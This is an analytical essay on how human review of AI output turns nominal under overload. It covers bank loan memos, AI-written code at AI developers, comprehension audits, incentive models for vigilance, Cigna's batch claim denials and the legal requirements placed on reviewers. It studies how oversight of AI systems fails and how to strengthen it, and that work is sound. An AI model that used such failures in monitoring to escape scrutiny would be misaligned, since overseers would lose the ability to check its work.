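Organizations usually respond to overload by hiring. Naito argues that hiring can't keep up if the load grows by a percentage each year while staff numbers grow by a fixed amount. An example would be a bank whose reviewing load starts at half its capacity and grows by 30% a year.

| Response | Years until the load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| Add a tenth of the original staff every year | 3.9 |
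| Double the staff once | 5.3 |
| Cut the load's growth from 30% to 15% a year | 5.0 |
| Hold the load at its present level | Never |

Each further doubling of the staff adds another 2.6 years and costs twice as much as the one before. Tools that make reviewers faster have the same effect, because a one-time gain in speed is equivalent to one round of hiring. Only a change in the growth rate makes a lasting difference. These figures follow from the assumptions, and Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

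According to Naito, review becomes nominal once the load persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. Nominal review is much the same failure as ceremonial review. The overload persists when people or organisations remain answerable for errors, capacity grows slowly, and anyone can easily submit more work. Patent offices meet all three conditions. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

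Flow-by-Flow, Naito's proposal, limits the work that enters review without judging its content. An AI that screened submissions for quality could make the same kinds of mistake as the AI that wrote them, and people who did the screening would use up the time that the limit is meant to protect. The proposal instead has three parts:

- Each submitter proves their identity and may make a fixed number of submissions per period.
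- Reviewers spend at most a set number of hours on review, such as 100 a week between them, and carry unfinished work over to the next week.
- A formula estimates how much work a submission will cause from things a clerk could count, such as its pages and references. A submission that scores too high, or exceeds the submitter's allowance, has to meet an extra cost before it joins the queue.

Naito's example of the extra burden is waiting in person at an office that checks identities. Someone with an unusually heavy submission might wait sixteen hours. The wait can't be copied as a document can, so a person who generates 100,000 drafts would have to wait 100,000 times. Naito invites less burdensome alternatives and doesn't recommend this one as it stands, because it would be hardest on people with disabilities and those who live far away.

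The cap on hours protects the time for each review, but if submissions keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, the backlog grows without limit unless the institution turns some away. Everyone can then see the overload, which hurried approvals would hide by looking like finished work.

In simulations, the full proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. Naito assumed the ranges used in the simulations, and the benefit disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to game the formula within about six years. The limits on submissions are the more reliable part of the proposal, and the preprint server arXiv already allows each submitter only two papers a month.

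Naito argues that if AI checks AI, someone must still verify the checker, and that a person who approves its results unverified certifies work that nobody has reviewed. But an organisation can test a checker on a sample of known errors without reading everything it clears, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Where such tests are possible, an automated check with a published miss rate may protect people better than exhausted reviewers. Naito's argument is stronger in fields such as patent law, where experts may disagree about what counts as an error and a rare failure can do great harm.

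A bank is in an easier position than a patent office because it decides how many memos its model drafts for signature. With 30 hours of review time a day, its officers can examine 90 memos properly. The bank could make the other 210 applicants wait, or it could openly let the model decide some loans on its own and audit a sample afterwards. Both options have drawbacks, but the bank would no longer claim 300 reviews when its officers had time for only 90.

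The officers' task would still be hard. At 18 memos a day and an error rate of 2%, each officer would see no bad memos on about seven days in ten. More time per memo doesn't make errors more common, which is why some researchers propose planting known errors in the queue.

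## Human review of AI-written code and research at AI developers

Companies that build AI models face the same problem as the bank. Their models write code and run experiments faster than staff can check the results, and some of this work goes into building the next model.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

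The line count is more useful for estimating the load on reviewers, who have to read the code whether or not it is productive. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours a day to read their code at the same pace. Anthropic predicts in one passage that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude, but writes in another that it already has.

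Part of the company's answer is an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so the automated reviewer can find errors that engineers missed. The test can't show whether it reviews better than engineers overall, because the sample includes only bugs that led to incidents and leaves out those that engineers caught. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer objects to sound changes.

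Anthropic's staff also correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, even on its most complex tasks. The company treats this trend as a sign that the code works. This evidence has the same weakness as an approval rate, because corrections would also become rarer if engineers stopped looking closely.

### What supervision consists of

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a measure that Anthropic published in September. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, where "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

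The definition could describe close supervision or almost none. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the person to understand the work. They also cite a July post in which Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, places Anthropic at a stage where automatic reviews do much of the checking and people step in only for exceptions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

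Those interventions are better evidence of human involvement than approvals are, because they changed what the agent did. But a researcher may step in because a run has crashed, without having read any of the code. OpenAI also says that people judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't describe how they check the results.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, according to Bodkin and colleagues. His figure covers all of Google, so it shows little about research at its AI lab, Google DeepMind. It also doesn't show what engineers do before they approve the code.

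Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months, and another described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These three people may not be typical.

An engineer at such a company could encounter all four mechanisms in one afternoon. When she opens a proposed change, she sees Claude's description and the automated reviewer's verdict before she reads any of the code. She hasn't written this kind of code for months. Either her team manages by exception and a tool has chosen which changes she sees, or she has far more changes to review than before, most of them sound. This example combines separate accounts, and nobody has published a study of how often this happens.

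Some evidence suggests that researchers still have judgement to contribute. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic selected both sets by how good the human choice was, so neither gives an overall success rate, but the results suggest that a researcher who always followed the model would sometimes give up a better idea.

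Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

### A company that doubled its output

The closest detailed measurement comes from a company outside the AI labs. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The firm gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

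The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. By then the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
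| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, so the falling shares don't mean that reviewers did less. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month and roughly doubled their silent approvals.

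Reviewers had twice the load, and most of the extra work ended in approvals without comment, as one would expect from people short of time. A silent approval isn't necessarily ceremonial, though, since someone can read a short change carefully and have nothing to add.

Reviewers at this firm don't seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. In the GitHub study described earlier, by contrast, reviewers became more lenient towards agents while approving less of people's work. He and colleagues also cite studies in which agents' pull requests merged faster than others but were less likely to be accepted,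 so the delay may be specific to this firm.

Careful review remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The firm's overall times recovered because more work skipped this kind of review, some of it through automatic approval.

### Why reverts stayed flat

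Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If thinner review had let many more serious bugs through, developers would have had to undo or repair more of their work.

He and colleagues also looked for later bug fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, authors opened a bug fix in the same project 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which someone who saw only the review figures might fear.

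Revert rates are much weaker evidence about damage that appears slowly. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security hole or a confusing design can go unnoticed for years. They may also patch a bug instead of undoing the change. With three times as many pull requests, a constant revert rate means three times as many reverts.

Flat reverts also don't show that the missing human reviews would have been useless. The automated reviewer may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or the code may have improved. Many of the old reviews may also have caught little. Half of all pull requests were already getting a human approval without comment, so some of that review could have been ceremonial before AI wrote most of the code. The firm's data can't separate these explanations.

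Reverts would probably be an even worse guide at an AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw in research code can carry over into a trained model, where it may be undetectable and where removing it requires retraining. A software firm can usually undo a bad change to its website much more easily.

### Review in open AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents became common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, about 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many tools leave none.

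People consistently reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI, so coverage in these projects did not fall steeply as it did at the software firm. They reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap depends on how one averages the projects. The figures for June 2026 are typical.

| How projects count towards the average | Reviewed, no traceable AI | Reviewed, traceable AI |
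|---|---|---|
| By number of pull requests | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| By number of active core contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The first method gives more weight to projects that merge the most pull requests, so a few projects that merge AI-written changes in bulk with little review can lower the overall figure. The second gives more weight to projects where many people work, and in those, reviewers looked at AI-written changes as often as at others. The second method better reflects how most contributors treat AI-written code, but the first is better for estimating how much of that code is merged without review. That amount matters because code merged in bulk can also contain bugs.

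The rate of review comments also fell, from 3.96 per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026 for changes without traceable AI. For AI-written changes, it was 1.44 in June 2026.

Most of this decline comes from longer pull requests. The published totals imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, or 770 if it had traceable AI use. Comments per reviewed change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1, with or without traceable AI use. That is a drop of roughly a quarter, close to the 22% in *Habituation at the Gate*. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read line by line.

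Review coverage was lowest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. Coverage fell less, to around 40%, in projects that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI, so some may have been making routine updates that needed little review.

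### Asking people to explain their work

Approvals and comments are indirect evidence of what people understand, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing their understanding directly with a comprehension audit. The audit resembles an oral exam on a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained.

Outside auditors work within the company for months and follow its projects. They pick some work at random and some because of warning signs, such as a fall in review comments, and study it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of about ninety minutes, where team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

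For each important aspect of the work, at least one person on the team must be able to answer questions. The team needs to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and to know the findings well. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems.

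The company doesn't need to audit everything to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of its work would fail, and the auditors pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work were failing, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% were failing, the chance would drop to 58%, and the company would need 90 audits to reach 99%. Random audits are therefore better at confirming that understanding has collapsed than at catching the problem early, so the auditors also follow up warning signs.

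In the paper's invented example of what a meeting might uncover, a team has built software that compares training runs and automatically promotes the best model. Every pull request had a review, and all the automated tests passed. The team's leader tells the auditors that the software leaves out any run that stops early. After a follow-up question, a colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win. Nobody in the room knows whether one has, and the team fails.

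In a second invented case, an engineer reruns a benchmark after an odd result and reports only the second run. He admits he can't justify excluding the first, but he still passes because he knows what he did and what remains unexplained. Bodkin and colleagues intend this outcome, since they want to detect lost understanding and deal with poor scientific judgement separately.

A pass is thus limited evidence that a team judged independently, because the team could understand its work thoroughly and still accept all of its model's conclusions. A failure is more informative, because people who can't explain a result are unlikely to have judged it from the evidence.

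Nobody has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time. They concede that if nobody fails, it could be because staff understand their work or because the audit is too easy. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has committed to having them test what staff understand.

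### From experiment to sign-off

A research result passes through several stages at which a person could form a view. Anthropic describes one project, published in April 2026, in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured success as the share of a gap that a method closes:

share closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

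The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric before they had any result to anchor on, so they could decide freely what would count as success. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role.

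The agents then designed the experiments, ran them and shared their findings with each other. A researcher could have formed her own view by looking at the raw output of a few runs, including failed ones, before reading the agents' interpretations. She couldn't have followed everything, since 800 hours is a hundred working days.

Anthropic doesn't describe who wrote up the result or how anyone checked it, so the next two steps are hypothetical. Suppose Claude writes a report that gives a floor of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a score of 79.4%. The researcher can confirm in seconds that this closes 97% of the gap, but she can't tell from the report whether the ceiling is right. If a properly trained strong model would have scored 85%, the same method closed only 78% of the gap. Unless the report includes the failures, she also can't tell whether the agents tried three methods or three hundred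 before reporting the best one.

When the reviewer signs, she can still object to a contradiction or an implausible number. To check more than that, she has to look outside the report, for example by retraining the strong model to check the ceiling or by choosing some runs from the logs herself. If she does neither, her signature mostly confirms that the report is consistent.

In the real project, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Nobody could have learned this from the 97% result alone, because it took a test in a different setting. A researcher who keeps such a test for herself, and decides beforehand what would count as failure, can still judge the result independently after agents have done all the earlier work.

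Decisions to release a model are harder to follow in this way. OpenAI states that people make these decisions, but not what they read first or how much of it a model wrote. An outside review can at least test the written case for a company's safety claims. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, given problems with its sample size and framing.

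## What a reviewer needs in order to judge independently

A researcher who wants to test an agent's result herself needs the raw logs, some computing time and a manager who will accept a delay, and a credit officer needs similar things. Each way a review fails points to something the reviewer lacked, and together these failures suggest seven conditions for independent judgement.

| Condition | What its absence looks like at the bank |
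|---|---|
| Access to the underlying evidence | The officer's screen shows the memo but not the accounts |
| A view formed before seeing the conclusion | Her notes give the memo's reasons in the memo's order |
| A working sense of ordinary cases | She can't say whether a 40% fall in cash is unusual for a toy shop in October |
| Current skill | She can follow the memo but couldn't assess the firm without one |
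| Enough time | An eighty-page file takes her no longer than a ten-page one |
| Power to change the outcome | She objects, and the refusal goes out anyway |
| No penalty for objecting | Approving takes one click, while objecting takes a written report |

Few organisations will manage all seven, so it matters which of them can make up for others.

A reviewer's skill and time can't make up for missing evidence. A skilled officer with a free afternoon can find contradictions in the memo, but she can't find the new contract that the memo leaves out. If she isn't given the evidence, the next best thing is the power to get it herself, by requesting the accounts or calling the owner.

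The power to change the outcome is just as hard to replace. An officer without it can still work through the accounts and reach her own verdict, but she will probably stop once she notices that the verdict has no effect.

Forming a view before reading the memo is the least necessary condition. An officer who reads the memo first can still overcome its influence by reading the accounts closely, and the experiments that changed the order found no reliable gain in accuracy. Forming a view first matters more when the file is ambiguous or when she is too busy to look beyond the memo.

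Skill and time can partly replace each other. A practised officer might need twelve minutes for a file that takes an out-of-practice colleague thirty. But extra time does little for someone who never learned to read a balance sheet, and even the best officer needs enough time to open the file. Reference material can replace some experience of ordinary cases. The bank could show reviewers typical cash levels for toy shops for each month, or include a few routine files alongside the unusual one, but this only helps with questions the bank has anticipated.

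A determined officer will sometimes object even when she expects to be penalized for it. A bank that relies on her courage will probably lose her less certain objections first, because she will risk a penalty only when she is sure. All of this is inferred from separate findings, since no experiment has removed the seven conditions one at a time.

### Comparison with Sterz and colleagues

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight instead of its failures. They take that purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

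- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on any available course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

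The two lists overlap as follows.

| Sterz and colleagues | Matching conditions among the seven | What the seven leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Power to change the outcome | Nothing |
| Epistemic access | Evidence, a prior view, a sense of ordinary cases, skill, time | Knowledge of how the AI system works |
| Self-control | Time, in part | Staying attentive when nothing happens |
| Fitting intentions | No penalty for objecting, in part | Wanting to find errors |

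The gaps in the last two rows are real. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A credit officer who sees no bad memo for days could work under all seven conditions and still lose focus in the same way. An officer who faces no penalty for objecting may still have no particular reason to look for errors. A bank can arrange the seven conditions, which make independent judgement possible but don't guarantee it.

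A bank also has some influence over its reviewers' attention and intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to designing reviewers' jobs, and suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes reviewers more likely to have fitting intentions. It accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

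Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their four conditions. They argue that it works through those conditions, since a competent person is more likely to gain epistemic access and to use their power well. That is reasonable for a definition, but a bank still has to plan for skill separately, because an officer's skill can fade while their access and authority stay the same.

The definition is also deliberately vague, since overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge and power. That makes the definition hard to apply to an officer who has the accounts, reads the memo first and always agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues recognise that anchoring undermines epistemic access, and mention withholding the AI's output until the reviewer has made up their mind. But their definition doesn't settle how much anchoring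 is too much. Checking whether the officer's verdict adds information about the truth avoids that question.

The two approaches differ on exception queues. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting cases as helpful, for example when a tool removes job applications that the AI clearly judged fairly, so that the reviewer has fewer to check. They don't consider that the reviewer then no longer sees ordinary applications. They do say that connecting such factors to the four conditions will need considerable empirical research.

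### Accountability without control

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. If the bank takes one of them away, the officer is no longer responsible in this sense, but she remains accountable because her name is still in the log.

Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of a system they had little control over.

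Suppose each loan officer gets 300 memos a day and can't open the applicants' accounts, and a refusal goes out after 72 seconds unless she objects. A sound firm is refused a loan and complains. The bank finds that the officer let the refusal through, sends her on a training course and closes the matter. The finding is accurate but incomplete, and the next officer will have the same 72 seconds. Blaming the officer is unfair and ends the inquiry before anyone examines the design of the review process.

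People in this position seem to notice that something is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how overseers see their own part, not whom others would blame. It still matters for the quality of review, because an officer who doesn't feel that the refusals are hers has less reason to put effort into the next case.

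A ceremonial reviewer isn't always in a moral crumple zone. An officer who has the accounts, enough time and real authority could judge independently, so if she simply copies the memo, it is fair to hold her responsible for a review that adds nothing. An organisation that finds a ceremonial review should therefore check what the reviewer was able to do before deciding whom to blame.

A reviewer who has authority only on paper is still in a crumple zone. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or taking an action that the workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. For example, an officer who can stop a refusal only by upsetting her manager has the power to stop it, but she is penalized for using it.

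Rules that look sensible can penalize reviewers for overriding the AI. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain their actions could make reviewers more attentive. But if a reviewer must file a report after every override, she may let an output stand when she has doubts she can't fully justify. The bank could ask for an equally short reason for approvals and objections. This would remove the imbalance but take some of her time.

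Targets can have a similar effect. In another example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager must invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in an AI's shortlist. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite candidates who look less suitable. A credit officer whose bonus depends on how much the bank lends would also have a conflict, because she would have much more reason to question the model's refusals than its approvals.

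### Paying people to stay vigilant

Removing penalties still doesn't give the officer a reason to check carefully. The bank could try paying her to do so, but in a model by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the more reliable an AI becomes, the more an organisation must pay to keep people checking it. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". This description of their model comes from a partly AI-generated article in Knowledge at Wharton, an outlet of the business school.

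A simplified version of the argument, with invented figures, shows why. The bank can see whether a decision turned out right but not whether the officer checked the memo, so it pays her a bonus b for each right decision. The model is wrong with probability ε. Checking takes effort that she values at c and is assumed to reveal any error.

If she checks, she ends up with b − c. If she approves everything unread, she still gets the bonus whenever the model is right, which gives her (1 − ε)b on average. Checking pays only if:

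b ≥ c / ε

The table assumes that checking a memo costs her £10 worth of effort.

| Model's error rate | Bonus needed per right decision | Checking is worth the effort if an error costs more than | The bonus is worth paying if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £100 | £100 | £1,000 |
| 2% | £500 | £500 | £25,000 |
| 0.2% | £5,000 | £5,000 | £2.5 million |

The last two columns differ because the bank pays the bonus on every right decision, and nearly all of those would have been right anyway. If the error rate is 2% and a wrong decision costs the bank £10,000, checking is well worth £10 of effort, but the bank would lose money by paying £500 a memo for it.

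Organisations may therefore delay adopting a better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. According to Knowledge at Wharton, any of these can be rational even where people and AI together would produce the best results. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes earlier work on similar trade-offs by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. It also notes that giving an AI too much authority can make people less motivated, as when drivers get lazy about checking their mirrors.

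The simplified argument depends heavily on paying the officer for right decisions. The bank could instead pay her £500 each time she catches an error. If she checked everything, she would earn that on one memo in fifty, so the scheme would cost only £10 a memo. But someone would have to confirm that each objection was correct, which is difficult when she stops a loan, since nobody will learn whether the firm would have repaid. She would also be tempted to object to sound memos unless she were penalised for false objections.

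Fining an officer for the errors she misses avoids paying her for the model's successes. But even a careful officer who catches 80% of errors would owe fines for the other 20%, and if objecting had no downside for her, she could protect herself by objecting to everything.

The model also assumes that officers weigh effort against pay, but many people want to do their job properly whatever the bonus. The Knowledge at Wharton article responds that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but it summarises a theory and doesn't measure how much those norms help.

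One suggested solution is an AI whose weaknesses people can predict. If all the errors in the 2% case fell in a tenth of the memos that reviewers could recognise, the error rate there would be 20%, and a bonus of £50 on those memos would be enough. This is another argument for exception queues, and it also fails if many of the model's errors are in cases that look safe.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

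The American health insurer Cigna shows what can happen when the aim is cheap review. In 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system, which doesn't use a language model, flags claims that don't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for particular illnesses. Medical directors, who are doctors Cigna employs to review claims, then sign the denials in batches.

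According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records, so they lacked evidence as well as time. Each month, Cigna sent the doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they were clearing these cases.

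The process made it profitable to deny small claims. Having a nurse and a doctor examine a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had been paying many small claims without this review. In 2014, it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

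One patient who appealed was a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, although he could hardly have had such a record without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

None of this shows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The former Cigna executive who developed the process said it picked out claims the company had a right to deny, and most of the denials based on its list may have been medically sound. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim and never opens the file can't tell which denials are wrong.

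Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and applies only after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In a press release, Cigna (2023) added that the process covers a small number of relatively low-cost procedures.

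Patients sued in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, largely because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the specific plan terms entitling them to payment. It also found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. The other three plaintiffs could continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

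The plaintiffs alleged that their plans promised a decision on medical necessity by a medical director. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because the plaintiffs themselves said doctors used the tool. The judge disagreed and held that a director who only "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision isn't making the decision the plan requires. He also wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

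At that stage the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he didn't decide what Cigna's doctors had done. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

Two plaintiffs remained by 24 August 2026, the date of the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent other patients as a class. The court's existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

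Both lawsuits are against Cigna, not the medical directors whose signatures were on the denial letters. In court, at least, the company hasn't been able to shift the blame to the directors.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Part of the California ruling depended on what Cigna's own plans had promised. Other rules require a genuine review whatever an organisation has promised.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A bank can't avoid this restriction just by adding a signature to each of its model's refusals. As the World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox explains, regulators don't count a token review, and they require the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

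The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in its audit toolkit. *Human review* calls for reviewers with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. They should have a manageable caseload and be able to influence senior decisions, and the organisation should log each override and the reasons for it. The toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers supply misleading information to see whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. These are the regulator's expectations and suggestions for good practice, not separate legal duties.

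Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies mainly to the company that supplies a high-risk system. The supplier must enable the person overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

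Sterz and colleagues analysed the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024 and found it uneven. It names automation bias but no other psychological problem, and it covers understanding the system's output but not its input. An officer could therefore be well trained to interpret the model's confidence scores without seeing the accounts behind them.

Some American states regulate medical reviewers directly. The California statute in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, also regulates how the reviewer decides. According to Knight's summary in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, a medical director must review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely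 on a recommendation from another source.

| Condition | GDPR guidance | ICO toolkit | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Arizona HB 2175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | All relevant data | Not specified | Help with interpreting the output | Individual review |
| Prior view | Not required | Not required | Awareness of automation bias | No sole reliance on a recommendation |
| Sense of ordinary cases | Not required | Relevant experience | Not required | Not required |
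| Skill | Relevant knowledge | Qualifications and training | Competence and training | Must be a medical director |
| Time | Not specified | Manageable caseload | Not specified | Not specified |
| Power | Authority to overrule | Authority to challenge | Ability to override or stop | The director makes the decision |
| No penalty | Not specified | Independence | Support, in general terms | Not specified |

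Signing denials in batches without opening the files, as the former Cigna employees described, would fail most of these tests. It is not an individual review, and a doctor who hasn't seen the records can't weigh all the relevant data. The practice might do better under Article 14, which mostly concerns whether the reviewer *could* have intervened, because a director who was free to leave a claim out of the batch arguably had that ability.

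The tests work less well on a conscientious officer who reads the memo, checks its figures against the accounts and always agrees with it. She has the authority, the knowledge and the data, and her check of the accounts means she doesn't rely solely on the recommendation. She would probably pass every test in the table. None of them requires her to form a view before she sees the model's recommendation. Arizona's demand for independent judgement comes closest to excluding her, but her file alone wouldn't show that she had broken it.

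Reviewers also need enough time, but only the ICO toolkit mentions workload. A law that requires an individual review without setting a minimum time allows very short reviews. A fixed minimum would be crude, because some claims are simple and reviewers could wait out the minimum while doing something else. A regulator could instead ask an organisation to compare its reviewers' available hours with the number of cases they sign.

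Organisations must also be able to prove that a review took place. In an article produced by the health software company CureIS Healthcare, Knight says that most health plans can show a log entry for an old decision, but far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation that existed at the time. Knight recommends preserving all of these. Such a record would show an auditor what the officer could have read, but not whether she would have objected if the memo had been wrong.

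## Designing and testing a review

The bank can find out whether the officer would have objected to a wrong memo only by giving her wrong memos. The result means little if she had no fair chance of catching the errors, so the bank should design the review before testing it. The seven steps below mostly follow from the failures described so far, and nobody has tested them together.

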